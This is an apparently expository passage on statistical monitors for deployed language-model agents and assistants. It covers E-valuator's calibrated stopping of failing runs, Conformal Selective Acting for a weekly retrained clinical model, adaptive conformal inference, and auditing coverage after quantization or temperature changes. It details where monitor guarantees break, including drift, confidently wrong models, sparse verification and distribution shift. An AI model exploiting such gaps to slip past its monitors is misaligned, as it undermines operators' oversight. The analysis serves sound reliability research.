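Repeated checks add a second problem, since false alarms can accumulate even when the scores at each step are calibrated. Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs will succeed, and after each of ten steps the verifier gives 100 runs a 10% chance of success and the rest about 54%. The low scores go to the same 90 failing runs every time, but to a different 10 successful runs. Each step's scores are calibrated, since 10 of the 100 low-scoring runs succeed. A rule that stops runs at 10% would stop 10 successful runs if it checked once, but it stops 100 over ten steps, for a false alarm rate of 20%. More than half of the 190 runs it stops would have succeeded.

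A separate false alarm limit for each step isn't enough either, because it doesn't determine the false alarm rate for the whole run. Coverage over several turns has the same problem.

### Evidence from the whole score history

E-valuator instead compares the score history with those of earlier runs. Let $S_1,\dots,S_t$ be the scores so far, and let $p_{\text{fail}}$ and $p_{\text{succ}}$ be the probability densities of such a history among failing and successful runs. The evidence against the run is the ratio

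$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{succ}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

A value of 3 means that this history is three times as common among failures as among successes.

Suppose that, given the scores so far, the next score is low in 60% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones. A low score then multiplies the ratio by 3, and a high one multiplies it by $0.4/0.8=0.5$. In a successful run, the expected multiplier is

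$$0.2\times 3+0.8\times 0.5=1$$

The average of $p_{\text{fail}}/p_{\text{succ}}$ over successful runs is 1, because averaging cancels $p_{\text{succ}}$ and leaves the total probability under $p_{\text{fail}}$. The ratio is therefore a martingale for successful runs, however strongly the scores depend on each other. By Ville's inequality, the ratio ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs, so a 10% limit on that fraction gives a threshold of 10.

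The threshold of 10 is somewhat too cautious when the ratio is exact. If a run starts with three low scores, the third raises the ratio from 9 to 27. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that such jumps past the threshold leave part of the permitted error unused. The ratio is still the best measure of evidence in the sense that, in failing runs, its logarithm has a higher expected value than that of any other e-process, whatever the stopping rule.

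### What goes wrong when the ratio is an estimate

Nobody knows the two densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from labelled past runs. For each step $t$ they train a separate classifier, a simple logistic regression, which takes the scores so far and predicts the chance $\hat g_t$ that the run will succeed. If $\hat\pi$ is the agent's overall success rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}$$

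The second factor adds the base rate, which the simple rule leaves out. For an agent that succeeds on 10% of tasks, the ratio reaches 10 when the predicted chance of success falls to about 1.1%. For an agent that succeeds on 90%, the ratio reaches 10 at 47%. In the example with 100,000 runs, a low score gives a ratio of only 2, which is weak evidence of failure.

An estimated ratio need not be a martingale, because nothing forces the classifier for step 5 to agree on average with the one for step 4. The test of tokens' "lift" had the same weakness. If the expected multiplier in a successful run can be as high as $1+\epsilon$, then $\hat M_t/(1+\epsilon)^t$ is a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality gives a weaker limit over $N$ steps:

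$$P\big(\hat M_t\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }t\le N\big)\le\alpha(1+\epsilon)^N$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, a nominal 10% becomes 16% over ten steps and 27% over twenty.

*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for a different problem, testing whether one variable helps predict an outcome once the others are known. In that problem, the excess at each step is proportional to the product of two estimation errors. Both errors can shrink as data arrive, so the total inflation may stay small. E-valuator's classifiers stay fixed once calibration ends, so their errors do not shrink during use. An operator also cannot calculate $\epsilon$ without knowing the true densities.

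The problem occurs in practice. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of E-valuator with the threshold $1/\alpha$ on solutions to math problems. It exceeded its limit at targets of 5% and 10% when the solutions came from the small model Mistral-7B, but not when they came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a variant called randomized Ville, which uses $1/\alpha$ until the last step and then a lower, randomly drawn threshold. This variant exceeded its limit on four of six data sets.

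### A threshold on each run's highest value

The repair does not need a martingale at all. A run crosses a threshold at some step exactly when its highest value crosses it, so each run reduces to one number:

$$M^{(i)}=\max_t \hat M_t^{(i)}$$

The worst-step method for answer sets over several turns uses the same reduction. Sadhuka and colleagues train the classifiers on half of the calibration runs, then compute these maxima for the $n$ successful runs in the other half. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest maximum, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

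$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,1-\alpha)\ge k\big)\le\delta$$

To see why, let $q$ be the value that a fraction $\alpha$ of all successful runs would exceed. The threshold is too low only if it is below $q$, which requires at least $k$ of the $n$ maxima to be below $q$. Each maximum is below $q$ with probability at most $1-\alpha$, so the probability that at least $k$ of them are is at most $\delta$. The false alarm rate is therefore at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, and at most $\alpha+\delta$ when averaged over calibration sets. A bad classifier lowers the detection rate but does not affect this guarantee.

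For a total error of 10%, the researchers set $\alpha=9\%$ and $\delta=1\%$. Even the largest of the $n$ maxima is a safe threshold only if $0.91^n\le 0.01$, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.91}=48.8$$

The method needs at least 49 successful runs in the half of the data that sets the threshold, and with fewer it never stops a run. That means about 98 successful runs in all. If the agent succeeds on 57% of tasks, the operator has to label about 172 runs. With the error split in the same proportions, the threshold half needs 116 successful runs for a 5% target and 765 for a 1% target.

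If a limit on the average false alarm rate is enough, the ordinary conformal rank rule achieves it with far less data. At 10% it needs nine successful runs. The two rules still differ with 100 successful runs, where the rank rule uses the 91st smallest maximum and the binomial rule with 9% and 1% uses the 98th. If no two maxima are equal, the binomial rule's false alarm rate then averages only 3%, so the operator detects considerably fewer failures in exchange for protection against an unlucky calibration set. In robotics, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) had already used conformal calibration to limit false alarms over a whole run.

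The binomial calculation also assumes that the successful runs are independent. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tested another system for stopping agents early. They ran each task four or eight times and kept all runs of a task on the same side of every data split, so that no classifier scored a task it had trained on. But they calculated their binomial bounds from the number of runs rather than the number of tasks, so the bounds are overconfident, as the pooled intervals were for new coding problems.

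### How well it works

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents on six data sets, three of mathematical problems and three of other questions. Two of the agents call tools, and the third is Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to score steps of reasoning. The researchers calibrated E-valuator on 20% of each data set, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. E-valuator's average false alarm rate stayed below the target on every data set.

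The table shows the results for HotpotQA, the questions that require facts from several documents, at a target of 40%.

| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last rule applies the same binomial method to the raw score. The comparison with E-valuator is not quite fair, because the two rules stop very different shares of successful runs. If no two runs had the same highest value, both rules would have the same average false alarm rate, however good the score was. The gap between 12% and 31% probably comes from ties, since a model that writes down probabilities tends to repeat a few round numbers.

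E-valuator still has an advantage after allowing for this. The first and last rows use the same score with different thresholds. Choosing between those two rules at random, in proportions that stop 31% of successful runs, would catch about 55% of failures, compared with E-valuator's 78%. On this data set, the history of scores evidently contains information that the lowest score does not.

That advantage does not appear everywhere. On the mathematical problems, Schirmer and colleagues found that a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score had about the same detection rate as E-valuator with its repaired threshold and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution. Sadhuka and colleagues had found E-valuator faster on MATH, where it needed 5.5 steps on average at a 30% target, compared with at least 6.8 for every alternative. The studies used different agents and verifiers.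 E-valuator caught the most failures on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, but the simple threshold caught the most on another set of harmful responses. An operator with a good verifier should probably try the simple threshold first, since it requires no classifiers.

### Tokens saved and successes lost

On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original 381,804 tokens and kept 86% of the agent's accuracy, which fell from 57% to 49%. This is a small gain over skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would also use about 84% of the tokens and get about 48% right. The alternatives did worse than random skipping, using more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy, presumably because they stopped runs near the end. E-valuator's best result, on one data set, was keeping 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

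Better signals can produce larger savings. Ruan and colleagues predicted failure from the agent's internal activations, which were informative from the first round in most of their tests. Their system searched over combinations of thresholds for the first six rounds. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, it saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens across six pairings of model and task. For a formal guarantee, they propose freezing the chosen thresholds and counting once, on fresh data, how many successful runs are allowed to finish. At 95% confidence, guaranteeing that 98% of successes are kept requires 149 successful runs, and guaranteeing 99% requires 299.

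*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the verifier with readable rules learned from past runs, such as whether the agent has repeated an action and the tool call has failed. The system then bets that the combined rule fires more often than a reference rate. On 120 test runs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, the system saved 34% of tokens. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones. This false alarm rate of 13.6% is very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from 3% to 35%.

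The theorem requires exchangeability within the successes and within the failures, not i.i.d. runs. It allows the same runs to be used for learning and calibration if swapping a few of them would hardly change the rule's behaviour. This flexibility makes the bound looser in small samples. With the experiment's 34 successful training runs, the simplified form of the bound would only limit the false alarm rate to about 36% at 95% confidence, even if swaps changed nothing.

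An operator can also stop runs without a guarantee. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the agent's own model predicts that it cannot finish the task. Across models, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failing runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Failures that continue and runs that look different

E-valuator's guarantee does not limit how many failing runs continue to the end. If the verifier's scores were uninformative, a rule with a 10% false alarm rate would catch about 10% of failures and still meet its limit. An operator who cares more about missed failures can swap the roles of successes and failures and calibrate on failing runs. Schirmer and colleagues did this with the simple threshold and kept missed failures within the target, but at strict targets the rule stopped many successful runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action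 Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which studies robots, applies binomial tests to both false alarms and missed failures. A rule can meet limits on both only if the scores separate successes from failures well enough.

Most alarms can also be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Suppose a rule stops 10% of successful runs and 70% of failing ones. In 1,000 Haiku runs, it would stop 90 successes and 70 failures, so most of its alarms would be wrong. In 1,000 Mistral runs, it would stop 26 successes and 518 failures.

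The limit is an average over successful runs, and it holds only if new successful runs resemble those in the calibration set. A successful run on a hard task may include several false starts and look much like a failure. If hard tasks become more common, the rule will stop more successful runs than the limit allows. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* therefore excludes unfamiliar successes from its guarantee. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies calibrated thresholds to robot tasks absent from calibration and reports that successful runs had similar-looking scores there. That is encouraging for those tasks, but the theorem does not cover them.

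Restarting the runs that the rule stops can cause the same problem. The agent has already scored poorly once on these tasks, so they are probably harder than average, and successful second attempts may get lower scores than the successes in the calibration set. An operator who plans to restart runs should therefore collect second attempts on such tasks, let them finish, and use them to calibrate a separate threshold for restarted runs.

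## A deployed model that keeps learning from feedback

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for models that change while they are in use. Its motivating example is a hospital that runs a small language model to answer clinical questions and retrains it every week on its own cases. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to be faulty, meaning that they fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The hospital can't pool its data with other hospitals, and it must stay within the limit at all times, not just on average over a quarter.

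Each time the model is retrained, its earlier calibration scores become out of date. The feedback on each answer also affects what the model learns next, so later answers depend on earlier ones.

The contract concerns selective risk, the error rate among released answers. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions and releases 400 answers, of which 40 are faulty. Then 4% of all questions got a faulty answer, but the selective risk is 10%. Khosravi and Huo tried an earlier method that limits only the share of all questions that get a faulty answer. On simulated data with a 10% limit, it kept that share at 4.2%, but 14.7% of released answers were faulty.

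### Three promises about time

A guarantee can hold at each moment, meaning that any one answer has at most a 5% chance of being faulty. The fixed-weight conformal bound for drifting data is a guarantee of this kind. Suppose 5% of hospitals install a model that is always wrong, and the rest install a perfect one. An answer from a randomly chosen hospital then has a 5% chance of being faulty, so the guarantee holds, even though one hospital in twenty receives only faulty answers.

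A guarantee on the long-run average limits the share of faulty answers over a long stream, but not within each shorter part of it. A hospital's assistant could meet a 5% limit over 1,000 patients even if it gave faulty answers to 50 of the first 100, as long as it gave none to the next 900.

The strictest guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, the running fault rate stays within its limit at every point in the stream. Neither example satisfies this. In practice, the limit has to include an allowance that shrinks as answers accumulate, because a single early fault can push the running rate above a fixed limit. With a fixed limit of 5%, one fault among the first 19 released answers is enough, and an assistant with a true fault rate of 3% has a 44% chance of at least one such fault.

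### A threshold that corrects itself

Adaptive conformal inference aims at the long-run average. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the usual conformal answer sets but let the tolerated rate of misses change after every round. Let $\alpha$ be the target, say 10%, and $\alpha_t$ the working rate at round $t$. The system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of earlier scores. It then learns the right answer, sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and updates

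$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate by 1.8 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the working rate by 0.2 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate stays level only if about one round in ten is a miss.

The proof has two steps. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the next update raises the rate. If $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. No update is larger than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

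$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Because $\alpha_{T+1}$ cannot leave its range, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.02$, this bound is $0.92/20$ after 1,000 rounds, or 4.6 percentage points. It limits how far the miss rate can fall below the 10% target. The same equation limits how far the miss rate can rise above the target to $(0.1+0.02)/20$, or 0.6 points. The miss rate over the first 1,000 rounds therefore lies between 5.4% and 10.6%. Over the first 100 rounds, it could be as high as 16%.

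The argument uses no probability, so it applies to any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an opponent who sees each answer set first. It also applies at every $T$, although the allowance is large when $T$ is small. The argument limits the share of misses over all rounds, not the selective risk in the hospital's contract.

A larger step reacts faster to change but makes the sets vary more in size. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, with which the miss rate could exceed the target by up to 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. They tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. A fixed threshold clearly failed on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive threshold stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year windows.

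In *Green SARC*, Besanson (2026) used adaptive conformal inference to forecast an upper limit on the number of tokens in each language model reply. The limit was meant to hold 90% of the time. Besanson calibrated on short conversations and then switched to long ones. A fixed threshold held for 98.8% of replies, while the adaptive method, with a step of 0.02, held for 90.0%.

The fixed threshold was too cautious, so its forecasts were needlessly high. The adaptive result is also less informative than it looks, because over the 29,314 replies in the long conversations, the bound keeps average coverage within 0.2 points of the target however the data behave. The test also had ideal feedback, since anyone can count the tokens in a finished reply, while checking whether a clinical answer was right is much harder.

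The same update can help train a model. *CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent, using the update to identify the agent's answers with unusually low confidence, and gave those answers half the usual weight. Together with a conformal filter on retrieved documents, this raised average accuracy on seven question-answering sets to 46.4%, from 40.0% for Search-R1, the system it built on. The method gives no guarantee about the answers users later receive.

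### Everything for nine patients, nothing for the tenth

A system can meet a long-run coverage guarantee without looking at any data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that achieves 90% coverage by returning the largest possible set in 90% of rounds and the smallest in the other 10%. These sets are useless. In a hospital, for example, nine out of ten patients would get a list of every possible diagnosis, and the tenth would get an empty list.

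Adaptive conformal inference uses the data, but it may reach its target only because it reacts to past mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2022) discuss this objection in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* and credit it to Bastani and colleagues. The method's working rate could swing from far too high to far too low, with the two kinds of error cancelling out.

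Later variants therefore also measure how well each set fits its round. Let $\beta_t$ be the highest working rate at which the set would still have contained the right answer. The pinball loss for using the rate $\theta$ instead is

$$\ell(\beta_t,\theta)=\begin{cases}\alpha(\beta_t-\theta) & \text{if }\theta\le\beta_t\\(1-\alpha)(\theta-\beta_t) & \text{if }\theta>\beta_t\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss per unit of distance is 0.1 when a set is larger than necessary and 0.9 when it misses. Each update in adaptive conformal inference takes a small step in the direction that reduces this loss. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed rate chosen in hindsight.

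We can detect the useless rule by measuring its regret. Suppose $\beta_t$ is always 0.5. The rule uses $\theta=0$ in 90% of rounds, with a loss of 0.05 each time, and $\theta=1$ in the other 10%, with a loss of 0.45. Its average loss is 0.09 per round, whereas a fixed rate of 0.5 would have zero loss, so its regret keeps growing for as long as it runs.

Gibbs and Candès keep regret low by running several copies of their method, each with a different step size. Copies with low recent losses get more weight, and each round the system picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Old losses gradually lose influence on the weights, so a copy with large steps can take over soon after an abrupt change. Gibbs and Candès proved that regret is small over every time interval of a given length, which rules out long stretches of badly fitting sets.

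Another approach makes the steps smaller over time. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the bound on regret then grows with $\sqrt T$, while with constant steps it grows in proportion to $T$. But shrinking steps are a poor choice for a model that changes every week, because the threshold would adjust more slowly to each new version.

Low pinball regret alone does not directly imply a coverage guarantee, according to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026). *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) proves that coverage does follow if a stricter form of regret grows slowly enough. But correct long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out.

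*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (November 2026) studies how close a method can stay to ideal answer sets on i.i.d. data if it must also meet the long-run target on every possible sequence. The problem is still open for data that drift, as a hospital's data do when it retrains its model.

### One bet for each release threshold

Conformal Selective Acting, from May 2026, aims for a guarantee on selective risk that holds at all times simultaneously. The model drafts an answer to each question and gives it a score, which is low when the model is confident. In the experiments, the model answered each question at least five times, and the score reflected how much those answers disagreed. A release threshold $q$ lets through every answer scoring at most $q$. The method considers 15 thresholds, from strict to permissive.

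Each threshold has its own e-process, the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe. With a 5% limit, unsafe means that at least 5% of the answers it would release are faulty. After each question, the wealth changes by the factor $1-\lambda X_t(q)$, where

$$X_t(q)=\begin{cases}0.95 & \text{if }q\text{ would release the answer and it is faulty}\\-0.05 & \text{if }q\text{ would release the answer and it is sound}\\0 & \text{if }q\text{ would withhold the answer}\end{cases}$$

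With a stake $\lambda$ of 0.5, a sound answer multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a faulty one by 0.525. The bet is fair at a fault rate of 5% and unfavourable at higher rates. Like the earlier bets, it remains valid when answers depend on each other. It also remains valid when the model changes between rounds.

With 15 thresholds and an error setting of $\delta=0.1$, the published algorithm certifies a threshold when that threshold's gambler reaches a wealth of 300. The hospital uses the most permissive certified threshold, or withholds every answer if none is certified. All the gamblers keep betting, including those for thresholds not in use, because a verifier checks withheld answers too.

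How long a certificate takes depends on the stake. Khosravi and Huo set it from the average of $X_t(q)$ so far, which they write as $\hat\mu$:

$$\lambda=\frac{-\hat\mu}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

with a floor at 0 and a cap of $1/(2(1-\alpha))$. They prove that, as the gap between a threshold's fault rate and the limit shrinks, certification time grows no faster than it has to. That result leaves out constant factors, which turn out to be large at a 5% limit. If every answer is sound, $\hat\mu$ is $-0.05$ and the stake is only 0.055, so each answer adds less than 0.3% to the wealth. Starting from a wealth of 1, a flawless threshold needs about 2,060 answers to earn its certificate.

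A threshold with a true fault rate of 3% needs about 13,100 answers on average. If it would release 100 answers a day, that takes more than four months, during which the hospital updates the model about 19 times. With a fixed stake of 0.42, the best one for a 3% fault rate, the threshold would need about 1,170 answers. Khosravi and Huo found that their adaptive stake did about as well as the best fixed stake, but they tested it with a limit of 30%, where the formula gives much larger stakes.

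### The 480 benchmark streams

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight benchmarks, each with six limits from 5% to 30% and ten random orders of the questions, making 480 streams in total. The running fault rate never exceeded its limit in any stream. The table shows six of the benchmarks at the limit the researchers chose for their main comparison. MedQA, PubMedQA, MedNLI and HEAD-QA are medical, GSM8K is school mathematics and CaseHOLD is law. The last column is the product of the two before it.

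| Benchmark | Limit | Selective Acting: released | Selective Acting: faulty among released | Adaptive inference: released | Adaptive inference: faulty among released | Adaptive inference: faulty among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% | 75.2% | 23.2% | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | 20% | 63.5% | 15.1% | 84.9% | 21.8% | 18.5% |
| MedNLI | 20% | 28.9% | 6.7% | 97.2% | 20.3% | 19.7% |
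| HEAD-QA | 20% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 84.4% | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| GSM8K | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% | 99.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| CaseHOLD | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 22.6% |

Adaptive conformal inference broke the limit at some point in each of these streams. But its faults as a share of all questions ended within the limit on these six benchmarks and the other two. Its final excess among answered questions therefore arises because the method counts all questions, including those it declined to answer. The final result would largely satisfy an operator whose contract counted faults per question asked.

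The 480 streams are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The method released no answers in 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit, so about a third of the streams were safe only because nothing was released. At the hospital's limit of 5%, it released answers only on GSM8K and none on the four medical benchmarks. Khosravi and Huo attribute such results to the lack of a safe threshold, which is consistent with the error rates of 21% to 31.5% for the model that answered the medical questions.

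Each stream also repeats the same questions and recorded answers in 30 shuffled passes. Each answer can therefore count up to 30 times as evidence for a certificate, and the certificates apply to that set of answers, not to new questions. By the calculation above, a single pass through GSM8K's 1,055 questions would have been too short to certify any threshold at a 5% limit, even one with no errors.

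Finally, the researchers counted violations only after the first 500 released answers, which leaves out the period in which the hospital most fears a cluster of faults. On MedQA with a 20% limit, starting the count after 100 released answers still gave no violations.

In another 160 streams, the questions came in deliberately difficult orders, such as easy ones first and hard ones later. Conformal Selective Acting was the only method with no violations on these streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings.

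### Models updated during the test

Khosravi and Huo also ran five models that kept learning, on a total of 10,300 questions. After every batch of 100 questions, they trained the model further on its own verified answers. They then replayed each model's recorded answers 20 times in shuffled order. They reported no violations in the 100 replays, and the method released at least half of the answers in each setting.

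The limits ranged from 15% to 40%, far looser than a hospital's. On HEAD-QA, the limit was 30% and the model's overall fault rate was 28.5%, so releasing every answer would have met the limit on average. With limits of 20% and 25%, the method released no answers on HEAD-QA. Shuffling also mixes answers from early and late versions of the model, which removes much of the drift that a live test should contain.

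For the model that solved competition mathematics, the researchers counted a violation only if the running fault rate exceeded the limit plus the allowance in their theorem. With a 40% limit, the running rate reached 57.7% in at least one replay, even after the first 500 released answers. This did not count as a violation, though it would have breached a customer's contract with a strict 40% limit.

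### How large the allowance is

The theorem limits the fault rate among the first $N$ released answers, for all $N$ at once, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The limit is

$$\alpha+\bar\nu+c_1\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}+c_2\frac{L}{N},\qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln\ln(eN+e)$$

where $\bar\nu$ is an allowance for drift that the operator declares in advance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants whose values Khosravi and Huo do not give.

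For $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 released answers, $L$ is about 5.1 and the square-root term is about $0.07\,c_1$. If $c_1$ were 1, the theorem would allow a fault rate of more than 12% under a 5% contract, and a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. The square-root term would fall to 1 percentage point only after about 55,000 released answers. Observed fault rates were usually well below the limit, so the method may perform much better than the theorem guarantees, but a hospital cannot cite the theorem as proof that it meets a 5% contract.

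### What can invalidate a certificate

The theorem assumes that the model and its scores change only between rounds, so nobody adjusts them for a question after seeing whether its answer was faulty. Weekly retraining satisfies this assumption.

It also assumes that stricter thresholds never have higher fault rates. This assumption can fail when a model is confidently wrong. If retraining teaches the assistant an outdated dose, all five of its sampled answers may give that dose, which will then pass even the strictest threshold. Khosravi and Huo calibrate the scores on held-out data so that lower scores go with fewer faults, but a later update can undo this calibration.

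The assumption about drift is the hardest to satisfy. In the basic version of the method, a certificate is permanent, which is safe only if a threshold that was safe once stays safe. Suppose the model has released 5,000 answers under a certified threshold, with a 3% fault rate, and the next update raises the rate to 8%. The average since the start will not pass 5% until the model has released another 3,333 answers, 267 of them faulty. Even a guarantee that holds at every moment can miss a bad month if it covers only this average, so the hospital also needs an alarm that detects changes in the fault rate.

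In the live mathematics test, the estimated safe threshold fell after three of the seven updates. Each estimate came from only 100 problems, so some of these drops may be noise. Khosravi and Huo treat the total movement as small enough for their theory, but seven updates are too few to tell whether that total would level off over a year of weekly retraining.

A second version of the method cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and restarts. To control the total error, it raises the wealth required for a certificate after each restart. With a 5% limit and weekly restarts, a flawless threshold would need about 1,990 answers to be certified in the first week and about 4,850 in the fifty-second. A hospital with fewer than about 1,990 questions a week would never release an answer. Larger stakes would shorten the wait considerably.

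The remaining assumption is that a verifier checks every answer, including those withheld. The guarantee covers only faults that the verifier can detect. In the benchmark tests, the verifier compared each answer with a known correct answer, which no deployed assistant has.

If the hospital's software can check a dose in a fraction of a second, the hospital could check every answer before release and withhold those that fail. No flagged answer would then reach a doctor, so the hospital would not need a statistical guarantee about flagged answers. The method is useful when the verdict arrives only after release, for example from a pharmacist who reviews the answer the next day. But pharmacists' time is expensive, and a hospital is unlikely to have them check every answer, especially answers it never released.

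### Feedback on only some answers

Late feedback is the easiest case. The hospital can queue unchecked answers and update the bets after the verifier checks them, as long as the model learns only from checked answers.

If the hospital checks only released answers, it learns nothing about more permissive thresholds. Khosravi and Huo note that the method then remains valid but stays at its current threshold permanently. If it has no certified threshold at the start, it releases nothing and receives no feedback, so it never starts releasing answers. An initial period in which someone checks unreleased drafts would solve this.

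A better solution is for the hospital to check answers at random, each with a known probability $\pi$, whether or not it releases the answer. It divides $X_t(q)$ by $\pi$ for checked answers and uses 0 for the rest. As in CELEUS, this leaves the expected value unchanged, so the bet remains valid. The maximum stake has to shrink in proportion to $\pi$, and the guaranteed certification time grows by a factor of $1/\pi$.

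Khosravi and Huo tested this on 200 mathematics problems with a 40% limit on the fault rate. The first certificate took 70 rounds on average with full checking and 705 with 10% checking. The fault rate crossed the limit in 1 of 20 runs with full checking and in 6 of 20 with 10% checking. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows some failures and an allowance above the limit, but it suggests that sparse checks are risky in a stream of only 2,000 questions.

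Adaptive conformal inference also needs the correct answer after every round. If the system checks rounds at random, it could update only on those rounds, and the bound would then apply to them. If it checks 100 of 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.02, the miss rate among the checked rounds can exceed the target by up to 6 points, compared with 0.6 points when it checks every round. Extending the result to the unchecked rounds adds about 3 points of uncertainty from sampling error.

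Sometimes the answer set determines what the system learns. If a doctor picks the right diagnosis from a list, the system sees it, but if the list does not contain it, the system may learn only that it was missing. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) handles such partial feedback by treating each possible threshold as a slot machine with an unknown loss, which depends on both misses and set size. The system has to try different thresholds to learn their losses. The paper proves that the excess miss rate is at most the average regret per round plus a term that depends on the design of the loss. Standard algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, even when questions depend on earlier answers, so long-run coverage approaches the target.

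Guarantees based on regret can require very long streams. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), expected coverage over $T$ rounds with $|M|$ candidate thresholds is at least the target minus

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{\sqrt[3]{T}}$$

For 15 thresholds, coverage could fall short by up to 43 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points after a million. Actual coverage may be much better than this worst case, but a single hospital would wait a very long time for a useful guarantee.

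Feedback that users volunteer is harder to use, because nobody knows the probability that a given answer receives any. Suppose 50 of 1,000 released answers are faulty. Doctors report 5 of the faults and confirm 285 of the 950 sound answers. The fault rate is then 1.7% among answers with feedback, but 5% among all released answers. If the assistant uses this feedback both to learn and to set its threshold, it will base both on the wrong rate. A pharmacist who checked 300 released answers chosen at random would estimate the true rate with a standard error of about 1.3 points, regardless of what the doctors report.

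## Noticing that the deployed model has changed

A coverage guarantee applies to the system the developer calibrated. A provider can alter that system without retraining it, for example by storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization) or by changing the temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how such changes affect answer sets. They ran eight small open models on four data sets with fixed answer options, under every combination of three precisions and four temperatures, while keeping the trained models, prompts and questions the same.

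The table shows average coverage across the models at a 90% target, with the deployed model at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Only the calibration settings vary.

| Data set | Same settings | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst other setting for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
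| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The calibration set for MMLU-Pro had 2,500 questions and the test set 8,000, so chance cannot explain a drop of 26 points.

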